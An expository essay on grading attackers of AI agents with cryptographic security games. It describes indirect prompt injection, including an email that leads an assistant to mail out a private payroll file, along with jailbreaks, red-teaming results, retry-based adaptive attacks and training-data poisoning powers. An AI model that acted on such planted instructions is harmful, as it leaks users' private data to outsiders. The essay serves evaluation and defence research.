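# Formal Adversary Hierarchies for Evaluating AI Agent Safety

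## What does it mean to define an adversary, and why does it matter for AI agents?

In cryptography and computer security, an adversary is a party who tries to make a system fail. The system's security depends on what that party can do. For example, a lock that stops a passer-by doesn't stop someone with a copy of the key. Cryptographers therefore define the adversary's powers before they judge a scheme, and they rank adversaries from weak to strong so that they can grade encryption schemes in terms other cryptographers recognise. A formal adversary hierarchy for AI agents would rank adversaries in the same way for software that reads mail, browses the web and acts for its users.

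*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) dates the practice of formally defining security to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali rigorously defined message privacy, the classical goal of encryption. Until then, the only reason to trust a cipher was that clever people had tried to break it and failed. Much of the current trust in AI agents is likewise based on failed attacks.

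### Agents and their attackers

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition: a system that uses external tools to carry out tasks for a user. The central component is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a command that sends a message, that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for it.

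An agent works in a loop, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. At each step the model receives its context, which consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task, every action so far, and every result the tools have returned. The model then produces an action, which is text and possibly tool calls. The software runs the calls and adds the results to the context, and the next step begins. The loop ends when the model produces an action with no tool call.

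An email assistant might have three tools, which let it read the user's inbox, open one private file (say, a payroll sheet) and send mail. An outsider who knows the user's address can send an email that instructs the assistant to open the file and mail back its contents. When the user later asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant calls its inbox tool, and the outsider's text enters the context alongside the user's request. If the model follows that text as an instruction, the assistant sends the file's contents to the outsider.

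This is an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party attacks through content that the agent reads while working. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces it to an old weakness in computer systems, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Current agents generally put both into one input. The Frontier Model Forum lists three conditions for the theft of private data, which some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": the agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. The email assistant meets all three. Its owner could block this particular theft by removing any one of them, but the assistant would be less useful.

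In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker, and tries to get the model to do something that its developer has forbidden. The user of the email assistant might ask it to write and send fraudulent invoices. As He and colleagues point out, the difference lies in who controls the input, and it changes what counts as a good response. Against a jailbreak the agent only has to refuse. Under an indirect injection the user's request is innocent, so an assistant that stops work at the first suspicious email has kept the file safe and failed the user anyway. It has to ignore the planted instruction and still summarise the rest of the mail. (Researchers also study the agent itself as a possible adversary, a kind of insider threat, but the adversaries considered here are outside parties and malicious users.)

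Developers look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means having people or programs attack the system before a real attacker does. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

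Red-teaming results are usually summarized by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the adversary succeeds. Each trial needs a yes-or-no check. For the email assistant, the check could be whether a message with the file's contents went to an address that the user never named. The ASR also depends on what the testers count as a trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The target was an agent running another of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning and without extra safeguards. Counting each attempt as a trial gives an ASR of 0.3%. Counting each scenario as a trial gives 17.5%, because at least one attempt succeeded in 7 of the 40 scenarios.

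A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the system under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on the defence or the system's earlier responses. He et al. observe that machine-learning papers tend to call an attacker adaptive for knowing the defence, while security researchers use the word for someone who refines an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. They propose the terms "defense-adaptive" and "iterative-adaptive" to distinguish the two, and their own strongest attackers are both. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defence and writes text to get around it, but the definition does not mention repeated attempts. "ASR under adaptive attack" therefore refers to a different adversary in each paper.

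### The security game

According to Rogaway, a cryptographic definition must specify what the adversary may do and when it has succeeded. The permitted actions are the attack model, and the event that counts as success is the goal. Cryptographers often combine the two in a security game, a contest with fixed rules between the adversary and a challenger, who runs the system and enforces them.

In the simplest such game, the challenger tosses a fair coin and hides it, and the adversary guesses how it fell. Someone with no information is right half the time, so a hit rate of 50% is no better than chance. Cryptographers correct for this with a quantity called the advantage, which for a fair coin is twice the hit rate minus one. An adversary who guesses right 60% of the time has an advantage of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Perfect guessing gives 1 and blind guessing gives 0. A hit rate of 40% gives −0.2,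 but this adversary is still a threat because it can reverse every guess and get an advantage of 0.2.

The game becomes useful when the coin decides what the challenger shows the adversary. Rogaway's first example tests a generator of random-looking bits. If the coin lands heads, the challenger supplies strings from the generator, and if it lands tails, truly random strings. The adversary receives them through an oracle, a component that answers queries without revealing its workings. Rogaway compares it to a button that returns one string per press. Suppose a useless generator always produces 200 zeros. The adversary presses the button once and says "heads" if the string is all zeros. This is always right when the coin is heads, and wrong on tails only if 200 random bits all happen to be zero, which has probability 2^−200. The advantage is therefore 1 − 2^−200, meaning the adversary can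 distinguish the generator's output from random strings almost perfectly.

Rogaway calculates the advantage as a − c, where a is the probability that the adversary guesses "heads" when the coin is heads, and c is the probability that it guesses "heads" when the coin is tails. This equals the coin formula, twice the hit rate minus one, because the hit rate is ½a + ½(1 − c). In either form, the advantage measures how much the adversary's behaviour depends on what the system is supposed to hide.

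In this example, the adversary's goal is to distinguish the generator's output from true randomness, and the attack model is permission to press the button. Allowing only one press would weaken the adversary without changing the goal. The grades for encryption schemes similarly combine a goal with an attack model.

Such definitions are valued mostly for the proofs they make possible. But Rogaway holds that they can be worth having without any theorems, because they let people say exactly what they need from a system, and blames a good deal of unproductive argument in cryptography on "muddled, definitionless speech". This precision may be the more relevant benefit for agents. Nobody has proved that a given language model will ignore every instruction planted in an email, but testers can still state which attacker they had in mind.

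Some researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI agents. In the games of *AgentSecBench* (2026), the challenger secretly flips a coin to decide whether to give the agent a harmless input or an adversarial version of it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines the attack model by a set of yes-or-no options, such as whether the adversary may see the model or inject text while it is in use. It measures the adversary's advantage as the increase in the rate of invalid results over the rate without an attack. By this measure, if the email assistant sent the private file to a wrong address in 1% of ordinary runs and 2% of runs under attack, the adversary's advantage would be 0.01.

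### Two reports of 2%

Suppose two teams test the email assistant and each reports an ASR of 2%. Team A wrote a single email in advance and placed it once in each of 1,000 test inboxes, and the assistant leaked the private file in 20 of them. Team B also ran 1,000 trials, but gave its attacker fifteen tries in each. After every try, the attacker saw what the assistant had done and could rewrite the email. At least one try succeeded in 20 of the trials, and Team B counted each of these as a win for the attacker. In the language of the coin game, only Team B's attacker could use the assistant as an oracle.

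Both teams report a 2% success rate, but Team B's result is a much stronger safety claim. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an email that fails once may work the next time. If every try with Team A's email had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of fifteen tries would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98^15, about 26%. If the email instead always works in 2% of inboxes and never in the others, fifteen tries do no better than one. Team A's result is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 2% to about 26% against an attacker who only repeats the same email, and an attacker who rewrites it between tries might do better. Team B's result already includes the retries and the rewriting. Spread evenly over the fifteen tries, it comes to about 0.13% per try.

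Team A's test is useful too. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that acts on it. Team A's 2% is the relevant number for that attacker, who would extract about twenty private files with one attempt per inbox. Anthropic also calls some of its own tests deliberately permissive, because they let the attacker train on the test scenarios and make many attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection every time they try. But it also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. A sensible buyer of the email assistant would want both teams' numbers, with a description of the attacker each one applies to.

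Published results are harder to compare than the invented pair. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared four developers' disclosures in mid-2026. Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent and, for some tests, showed how the attacker's success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Google had published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a public benchmark of 97 tasks. Research papers also differ in how they define the adversary. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which describes a way to train agents to resist injection, criticizes some earlier work for letting the attacker alter the agent's surroundings at will, and limits its own attacker to realistic entry points such as web pages and inbox messages.

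Every safety result for an agent could name its adversary on a shared, ordered scale. The name would stand for an adversary profile, the agent tester's counterpart of the attack model. The profile would specify what the attacker may write, control, see and know in one test, and what resources it may use. Names alone would distinguish Team A's 2% from Team B's, though a careful paragraph in each report would too. Ordering the profiles is more ambitious. If an assistant withstands every attacker with Team B's powers, it also withstands every attacker with Team A's, because an attacker with fifteen tries can use the first to send the prewritten email and skip the rest. A reader could infer this from the grades alone, without rerunning any tests.

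But the inference is about all attackers of a given kind, and a test involves only some of them. Team B's attacker may never have thought of Team A's email. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar point about a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts to subvert an AI assistant had failed. He said that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through, and that he would not rely on such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

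People also disagree about how strong the adversary in a definition should be. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* argues for a realistic attacker because an all-powerful one cannot accurately reflect real-world performance. Rogaway defends the opposite choice for the basic components of cryptography, where definitions give the adversary powers that few real attackers have. Those definitions are justified because good ciphers appear to meet them and cryptographers can build on the result. They were never meant to describe real attackers. It is much less clear whether any agent could meet such a pessimistic standard.

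## How does cryptography grade adversaries, and what do the grades achieve?

Cryptographers developed their pessimistic assumptions about adversaries in stages, starting with an adversary who could only eavesdrop. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient has the secret key needed to decrypt it. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) assumed an adversary with a computer, the public key, an intercepted ciphertext (an encrypted message) and some idea of what people tend to write.

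Earlier designers had tried to make it hard to recover a message from its ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief, because close friends still recognise the wearer and strangers can still see height and hair colour. Their more ambitious goal was for the ciphertext to reveal nothing about the message, and they defined this precisely using yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answer to some question is "yes" for 70% of messages. An adversary who always says "yes" is right 70% of the time without looking at the ciphertext. An adversary who looks at the ciphertext and is right 71% of the time has an advantage of 0.01. A scheme is secure at that level if no adversary gets a larger advantage on any question that is easy to evaluate.

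No scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext can pass, because whether the ciphertext is an even number is then a fact about the message, and the adversary can learn it by looking. Encryption therefore has to use randomness, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts. Goldwasser and Micali also remarked that any definition of security depends on assumptions about the adversary's behaviour, and that they were assuming an eavesdropper "at present".

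### Grading attacks and breaks separately

The first full scale was for digital signatures. A signer computes a signature from a message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the public key. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that people called such schemes "secure" without saying against what kind of attack, so it was no surprise when an unforeseen attack later broke them. They graded attacks by the signatures that the enemy gets to see, from weakest to strongest:

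- **Key-only:** the enemy has the public key and no signatures.
- **Known-message:** the enemy sees signatures on some messages but doesn't choose the messages.
- **Generic chosen-message:** the enemy chooses a list of messages for signing, without regard to the signer's public key.
- **Directed chosen-message:** the enemy chooses the list after seeing the public key, but before seeing any signatures.
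- **Adaptive chosen-message:** the enemy chooses each message after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues graded the damage to a signature scheme on a separate scale from the attacks. In a total break, the enemy computes the secret key. In a universal forgery, the enemy finds another efficient way to sign any message. A selective forgery is a signature on one message that the enemy picked in advance, and an existential forgery is a signature on at least one new message, which may be nonsense. The best claim a designer can make is that even the strongest attack, an adaptive chosen-message attack, doesn't produce the mildest break, a single existential forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for their scheme, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard.

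An earlier scheme by Michael Rabin shows why one scale would not have been enough. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. A signature on M is a square root of M modulo n, a number whose square leaves the remainder M when divided by n. If most numbers count as valid messages, an enemy limited to a known-message attack can't forge a signature on a selected message unless they can factor n. But an enemy who can choose messages can pick a random x and ask for a signature on x² mod n. The signer returns some square root y. Half the time y is neither x nor −x, and then x + y shares a prime factor with n, which gives the enemy the secret key. For example, with n = 77 and x = 10, the enemy asks for a signature on 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. If the signer returns 45, the sum is 55, which shares the factor 11 with 77.

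Forging a signature in Rabin's scheme is as hard as factoring under one attack, but a slightly stronger attack breaks the scheme totally. Some cryptographers thought this was unavoidable, because a proof that any forger can be used to factor n seems to let an enemy factor n by using the honest signer as the forger. Goldwasser and colleagues disproved this with their own scheme. They also argued that the adaptive attack is natural, because a notary signs more or less arbitrary documents on demand.

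### The encryption game under three attacks

Encryption later got stronger attacks of its own. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, put them into one security game:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length, x₀ and x₁.
3. The challenger tosses a hidden fair coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result, the challenge ciphertext.
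4. The adversary guesses which message it contains.

The two messages must be the same length because encryption isn't meant to hide length. The adversary's advantage is twice its success rate minus one, as in any game where it guesses a coin flip. This goal is called indistinguishability (IND). Goldwasser and Micali had shown that, against an eavesdropper, it is equivalent to the 1982 demand that a ciphertext reveal nothing, although it looks narrower.

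In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA), the adversary gets no help beyond the public key, which lets it encrypt any message it likes. That is enough to defeat a deterministic encryption scheme, because the adversary can encrypt x₀ itself and compare the result with the challenge.

In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1), the adversary can also use a decryption oracle, which decrypts any ciphertext submitted to it, but only before step 3. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, by analogy with someone who can use a colleague's computer only while the colleague is at lunch.

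In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA2), the adversary keeps the oracle after step 3 and may submit anything except the challenge ciphertext. Plain RSA, a public-key scheme, is still vulnerable under this restriction. Its public key is a pair of numbers n and e, and the ciphertext of a message m is mᵉ mod n. With n = 33 and e = 3, the message 4 becomes 64, which leaves the remainder 31. The adversary may not submit 31, but can multiply it by 2³ = 8 and submit the result, which is 17 modulo 33. The oracle returns 8, which the adversary halves to recover the message.

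### Two goals, three attacks, six notions

This trick works because RSA ciphertexts are malleable, meaning that someone who can't read a message can still change it in a controlled way. Non-malleability (NM), the other goal that Bellare and colleagues considered, rules this out. The adversary wins if it turns the challenge into a different ciphertext whose message is meaningfully related to the original, such as x + 1 when the original is x. In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder who could do this could always outbid a rival by one without learning the rival's bid. Some relations hold by luck, so the adversary's advantage is how much more often the relation holds for the real message than for a random one.

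Combining two goals with three attack models gives six notions of security. For every pair, Bellare and colleagues proved either an implication (every scheme that meets the first notion also meets the second) or a separation (some scheme meets the first but not the second). The separations assume that at least one scheme meets the first notion.

| A scheme that meets | also meets | but may fail |
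|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | none of the others | all of the others |
| IND-CCA1 | IND-CPA | NM-CPA, NM-CCA1, IND-CCA2, NM-CCA2 |
| NM-CPA | IND-CPA | IND-CCA1, NM-CCA1, IND-CCA2, NM-CCA2 |
| NM-CCA1 | NM-CPA, IND-CCA1, IND-CPA | IND-CCA2, NM-CCA2 |
| IND-CCA2 | all of the others | none |
| NM-CCA2 | all of the others | none |

Many of the implications are trivial, because an adversary with an oracle can choose not to use it. NM also implies IND under each kind of attack. An adversary who can tell which of two messages is in the challenge can take that message, flip every bit, and encrypt the flipped message with the public key. The result is a new ciphertext of a related message, so breaking IND also breaks NM.

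IND-CCA2 guarantees non-malleability, which is surprising because non-malleability isn't part of its definition. Suppose an adversary could turn the challenge into a different ciphertext with a related message. It could submit that ciphertext to the decryption oracle, which has to decrypt anything except the challenge. If the answer is related to x₀ in the expected way, the adversary guesses x₀, and otherwise it tosses a coin. An adversary that can alter ciphertexts can therefore also tell them apart, with half the advantage. This makes IND-CCA2 and NM-CCA2 equivalent, and both are stronger than the other four notions.

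IND-CCA1 and NM-CPA are incomparable, meaning that neither implies the other. To show that IND-CCA1 doesn't imply NM-CPA, Bellare and colleagues start from any IND-CCA1 scheme and encrypt each message twice, once as it is and once with every bit flipped. Decryption ignores the second half. Anyone can swap the halves to get a valid ciphertext of the flipped message, so the scheme is malleable and fails NM-CPA. It still meets IND-CCA1 because the adversary loses access to the decryption oracle before receiving the challenge, and so can't use it to decrypt the swapped ciphertext.

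In the other direction, NM-CPA does not imply IND-CCA1. Non-malleability stops an adversary from altering the challenge ciphertext and having the oracle decrypt the result, but it doesn't stop decryption queries from revealing information about the secret key. Bellare and colleagues build a scheme that two such queries break completely. They add a random string u to the public key and another, v, to the secret key. When the oracle receives u with a special marker, it returns v, and when it receives v with the marker, it returns the secret key. An adversary without an oracle never learns v, so the scheme remains non-malleable under CPA.

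A similar trick separates NM-CCA1 from NM-CCA2. The oracle first issues a password for a particular ciphertext, then decrypts that ciphertext in disguised form for anyone who supplies the password. The adversary can't get the password in advance because it doesn't yet know the challenge ciphertext.

The separations show that no general proof can derive one notion from the other, but not that the schemes people use satisfy one and fail the other. The counterexamples can be schemes nobody would deploy, such as one that gives out its secret key on request.

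### An artificial adversary becomes practical

Bellare and colleagues conceded that chosen-ciphertext attacks look rather artificial if taken too literally, because the adversary has a decryption oracle but cannot use it on the one ciphertext it cares about. They answered that something very like this happens when two computers use encryption to agree on a session key, and that schemes meeting the stronger notions are harder to misuse.

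In the same year, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed how to mount such an attack on SSL 3.0, a protocol for securing web connections. A browser using SSL padded a secret to a standard format and encrypted it with the server's RSA key. The padded block began with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte and then the secret. The server decrypted the block and, if the format was wrong, sent an alert and closed the connection. Anyone who sent the server a ciphertext could therefore learn one bit about its contents, namely whether the format was right.

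The attacker first records a ciphertext c, whose padded message m is unknown. It then multiplies c by sᵉ for some number s, as in the example with 33, and sends the result to the server, which decrypts it to m·s mod n. Most values of s fail the check. When one passes, the attacker knows that the first two bytes of the product are 00 and 02, so that

2B ≤ m·s mod n < 3B, where B = 2^(8(k−2)) and k is the length of n in bytes.

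For a typical key, this band covers about one in 65,000 possible values, and a success confines m to a set of short intervals. The attacker uses what it has learned to choose the next s. Once only one interval is left, each further success cuts it roughly in half, until one value remains.

Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack needs about 2²⁰ ciphertexts, or one million, for a 1,024-bit key. Nearly all of them are used to find the first few that pass the check, since a random ciphertext passes only about once in 360,000 tries. In experiments with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million ciphertexts. The experiments used an oracle that Bleichenbacher wrote, but a colleague, Hal Finney, examined three real SSL servers. One checked only the format. Another made further checks but sent different alerts for different failures, which still allowed the attack.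 Only the third leaked nothing through its alerts.

Bleichenbacher's attacker was much weaker than the adversary in the CCA2 game, who in reply to every query gets either the whole decrypted message or a notice that the ciphertext is invalid. A proof of IND-CCA2 security would therefore have covered Bleichenbacher's attacker even if the proof's author had never thought about error messages, which is a good argument for pessimistic definitions.

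This protection is incomplete because the game assumes that decryption reveals only its final answer. Version 2 of the RSA standard adopted a padding method with a proof against chosen-ciphertext attacks, but software that reveals which step of decryption failed can make those attacks possible again. Bleichenbacher also noted that response times could leak the same bit as the alerts. *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) notes that TLS 1.3, a successor to SSL, removed this use of RSA.

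### Counting the queries

CCA1 and CCA2 specify when the adversary may use the decryption oracle but not how often. *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes* (Phan and Pointcheval, 2004) introduced levels that also limit the number of queries. At level (i, j), the adversary gets at most i decryption queries before the challenge and at most j after it. CPA is (0, 0). CCA1 allows any feasible number before the challenge and none after, and CCA2 allows any feasible number in both phases. Bleichenbacher's attacker records the ciphertext first and then makes about a million queries, so it belongs near (0, 1,000,000), although each answer reveals only one bit.

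Queries after the challenge look more valuable, because they can depend on it. One might expect that enough of them would make up for a missing earlier query. Phan and Pointcheval's Theorem 12 proves otherwise. For any m and n, there is a scheme that resists every adversary with m queries before the challenge, however many it has afterwards. The same scheme resists every adversary with n queries after the challenge, however many it had before. But it falls to an adversary with m + 1 before and n + 1 after. (The proof assumes that IND-CCA2 schemes exist, along with some other standard components.)

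The scheme hides a flaw behind two chains of queries. It has one weak message, which the adversary doesn't know at the start. When m = 2 and n = 3, the adversary needs two queries to follow the first chain from a public value through random-looking values to the end, and a third to convert the last value into the weak message. It then submits the weak message as x₀ and any other message as x₁. The second chain starts at the challenge ciphertext, and three queries lead to its last value, which serves as a password. A fourth query, using the password, makes the oracle decrypt the challenge, but only if the challenge contains the weak message. The adversary therefore answers x₀ if the oracle returns a message and x₁ if it returns an error.

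An adversary with only two early queries doesn't know the weak message when it has to choose x₀ and x₁, and it can't use later queries to choose again. An adversary with only three late queries can get the password but has no query left to use it. Extra early queries don't help, because the second chain starts from a ciphertext that doesn't exist when those queries are made.

A scheme can therefore fail IND-CCA2 even if it resists every attack whose queries all come before the challenge and every attack whose queries all come after it. With m = n = 0, one query in each phase is enough to break it.

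Phan and Pointcheval had practical reasons for this finer scale. Real attackers may get only a limited number of queries, and a designer can build a scheme to withstand that number. Some attackers also start only after a ciphertext has been sent, when they realise that it matters. Bleichenbacher's attack, as published, would have failed against a server that changed its key after every thousand malformed messages, though an attack that needed fewer messages might still have worked.

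### Asymptotic and concrete security

Each of these notions needs a limit on the adversary's computing time, because an adversary with enough time can try every key. Rogaway describes two ways to set the limit.

In the asymptotic approach, a scheme has a security parameter n, such as its key length, that users can increase. The scheme is secure if every adversary whose running time is polynomial in n (it grows no faster than some fixed power of n) has only negligible advantage. Negligible means that for every constant c, the advantage is smaller than 1/nᶜ for all sufficiently large n. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ isn't. This approach gives a yes-or-no verdict, which makes a table like the one above possible, but the advantage might become that small only at key lengths that nobody uses.

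In concrete security, the cryptographer states the adversary's advantage as a number for a given time and query budget, and leaves the user to decide whether that number is small enough, rather than calling a scheme simply "secure". For example, Phan and Pointcheval call a scheme (t, ε, i, j)-IND secure if no adversary with running time t and query limits i and j has an advantage above ε.

An implication between two security notions can be worth less in concrete terms than in asymptotic ones. Suppose the proof that one notion implies another multiplies the bound on the adversary's advantage by the number of queries. Asymptotically the loss doesn't matter, because a negligible quantity times a polynomial one is still negligible. Concretely, if the bound under the first notion is 2⁻⁴⁰ and the adversary makes 2³⁰ queries, the bound under the second is 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, which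 could be unacceptable. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) took four asymptotically equivalent notions of chosen-plaintext security for encryption with a shared secret key and classified them as stronger or weaker by how much each conversion loses. The step from IND-CCA2 to NM-CCA2 loses little by this standard, since the bound grows only by a factor of two.

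Rogaway, who helped popularise concrete security, thinks the habit of stating results asymptotically widened the gap between theorists and practitioners, who mostly worked with ciphers that have no natural parameter to increase. Still, an experienced reader can usually extract concrete numbers from an asymptotic proof, and Rogaway thinks the central idea of a definition is the same in both approaches.

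### What the grades achieved

The grades let people compare security claims and draw conclusions that a scheme's designers had not. Shortly before the 1998 table appeared, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup proved that an efficient new scheme met IND-CCA2. The table showed that their scheme was also non-malleable, without another proof. Moni Naor and Moti Yung had proved that an earlier scheme met IND-CCA1, and anyone could see that this was a weaker guarantee without studying either design.

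The grades also made encryption schemes usable as components. Bellare (1999) explains that people ultimately want a protocol, such as a way for two parties to communicate privately. Protocol designers can't foresee everything an attacker will feed into their protocol, and they don't have to if the encryption scheme is strong enough. According to the 1998 paper, the designers of Secure Electronic Transactions, a card payment protocol, chose a scheme that achieved more than IND-CPA, and their protocol would have been wrong with one that achieved only IND-CPA.

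Combining graded parts still requires care. For a long time, people who wanted both privacy and authenticity combined a mechanism for each. Rogaway recalls that hardly anyone noticed that the combination needed its own definition, even though some ways of combining the mechanisms don't work. After cryptographers had defined the combined goal, the US National Security Agency released an efficient scheme for it. Rogaway broke the scheme in less than a day and credits the definition, which made it obvious what to attack.

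Definitions can be wrong too. In an early definition for distributing session keys, Bellare and Rogaway included a seemingly harmless rule that the adversary's test of a key had to be the last move in the game. They removed the rule after Charles Rackoff found an example showing that the definition was too weak for some applications that would use the keys.

Finally, each separation comes with a scheme that meets one notion and fails another, so cryptographers know what a grade leaves out. For instance, IND-CCA1 does not guarantee security against an attacker who can still get ciphertexts decrypted after seeing the challenge. One such query breaks the scheme that encrypts every message twice, once with its bits flipped. The attacker swaps the two halves of the challenge, has the result decrypted, and flips the bits back to recover the message.

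## What would a security game for an AI agent look like?

Machine-learning researchers borrowed security games from cryptography to study whether a trained model reveals its training data, before anyone wrote such a game for an agent. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), collected these privacy games and rewrote them in one format.

In the simplest game, an adversary tries to tell whether a record was used to train a model. The challenger draws a set of records from some population, trains a model on them and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it picks a record from the training set, and on tails it draws a fresh one from the same population. The adversary gets the model and the record, and guesses how the coin landed. If the training records all belong to patients with an infectious disease, an adversary who guesses reliably can identify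 people who have it.

Small changes to this script change what the game measures. The result describes the average person if the challenger picks the record at random, but the person most at risk if the adversary picks it, because the adversary can choose someone unusual. The adversary may hold the model itself (white-box access) or only an oracle that runs it (black-box access), and the challenger can program the oracle to stop answering after N queries. Salem and colleagues found published versions of the membership game whose details differ enough to alter the results substantially. They also proved either an implication or a separation for every ordered pair among five adversary goals in privacy, the same kind of analysis Bellare and colleagues had done for encryption.

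They prefer advantage to the attack success rate (ASR) because, as with Goldwasser and Micali's yes-or-no questions, an adversary can often be right without using the system. If G is the success rate without access to the model, their advantage is (ASR − G)/(1 − G). When 90% of patients test negative, always guessing "negative" gives G = 0.9, so an adversary who infers test results correctly 95% of the time has an advantage of 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. When G is 1/2, the formula becomes the familiar 2 × ASR − 1.

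An agent's attacker usually wants to make something happen, not to guess something. For example, the outsider who writes to the email assistant wants to receive a file. A game for agents therefore needs a rule for what counts as a win, and an estimate of how often the same thing would happen without an attack.

### The AIOracle game

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, by Federico Villa and colleagues, uses one game for classifiers, chatbots and agents by treating each as an "AIOracle", a system with two phases. In the learning phase, the system builds a model over several rounds, such as pre-training and fine-tuning. In the inference phase, the model takes a prompt from the user and a context from the surrounding software, and returns a result.

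In an agent, the model's output can be a small program. If the user asks for a summary of unread emails, the model first returns a program that fetches the emails, calls the model again to summarise them, and sends the summary to the user. An instruction planted in an email can take effect during the second call.

A set of flags describes the adversary's powers. There are four kinds: see_model, inject_learn, inject_infer and black_box. The first two apply to particular learning rounds, so an adversary might be able to tamper with fine-tuning but not pre-training. The full game runs as follows:

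1. The challenger starts with an empty model, and the adversary with empty notes.
2. At the start of each learning round, the challenger draws that round's training data from the available sources.
3. If the adversary has see_model for the previous round, it sees the model as it now stands.
4. The adversary proposes altered training data and updates its notes.
5. If the adversary lacks inject_learn for this round, the challenger discards the proposal and keeps the original data.
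6. The challenger trains the model on the data it has kept, and the next round begins.
7. After the last round, see_model gives the adversary the finished model, and black_box gives it an oracle that runs the model on any prompt and context.
8. The adversary writes a prompt and a context. If it lacks inject_infer, the challenger replaces the context with a blank.
9. The challenger runs the model on the prompt and context.
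10. The adversary loses if the result is acceptable or if the win is trivial. Otherwise it wins.

A predicate φ takes the prompt, the context and the result, and is true if the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. The violation predicate is its negation. No program can compute φ in general. A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins. For example, an adversary who controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. The wrong answer would not be evidence about the system's security, just as decrypting the challenge ciphertext on request would not be evidence about an encryption scheme's security. If the adversary can't influence the training data, no win counts as trivial.

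Villa and colleagues also want φ to cover confidentiality, because a game that protects every training record can make a model useless. They consider a privacy game in which the adversary picks two training sets that differ in one record and guesses which one the challenger used. Suppose a classifier learns from n labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and no adversary guesses right with probability above ½ + ε. Changing one label then has little effect on the classifier's answers. But someone could change the labels one at a time until every cat is labelled a dog, at which point a good classifier would have reversed all its answers. Since n small effects have to add up to that reversal, the classifier's accuracy can be at most ½ + nε. With 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, that is 60%. (The argument assumes that the classifier learns equally well whichever name goes with which animal.)

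The shared format makes it possible to prove a limit on how often two models fail together. Suppose one model proposes results and another, the checker, accepts or rejects them. A result breaks the combined rules only if at least one model fails at its own job, so the pair's failure rate is at most the sum of the two models' rates. If each fails in 1% of ordinary cases and no adversary has an advantage above 0.01 against either, an adversary wins against the pair at most 4% of the time. This bound holds only if each model can withstand an adversary with the same flags, so testing the checker only against weaker attackers isn't enough.

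### What the flags leave out

The adversary's advantage is its win rate minus 1 − p, where p is the system's completeness, roughly the probability of an acceptable result when nobody attacks. But the formal definition requires the result to be acceptable with probability at least p for every efficient algorithm that writes a prompt and a context without seeing the model, including one that writes a malicious email. If a prewritten email makes the assistant leak in 9% of runs, p can't be higher than 0.91. The email's advantage is then at most 0.09 − 0.09 = 0, even if the assistant leaks in only 1% of runs with ordinary mail. Taken literally, the definition gives no advantage to any static attack by someone who never sees or queries the model. Villa and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, since they describe completeness as behaviour in the absence of an adversary. Defining the baseline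 over a fixed set of ordinary inputs would solve the problem.

The flags are also coarse. An adversary with black_box may query the model any number of times, within the general limit on its computing time. Villa and colleagues list the number of prompts, the number of conversational turns and the effort of writing the attack as measures of how demanding an attack is, but the game doesn't use them. Adding the counter from the privacy games would take one line. The game also has no grey-box setting, in which the adversary knows part of the model or system.

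The inject_infer flag grants too much at once. An adversary with the flag writes the entire context, which can include the developer's system prompt, retrieved documents and the output of every tool. Someone who can email the user therefore gets the same grade as someone who can rewrite the assistant's instructions. The game does not record which tools the adversary controls.

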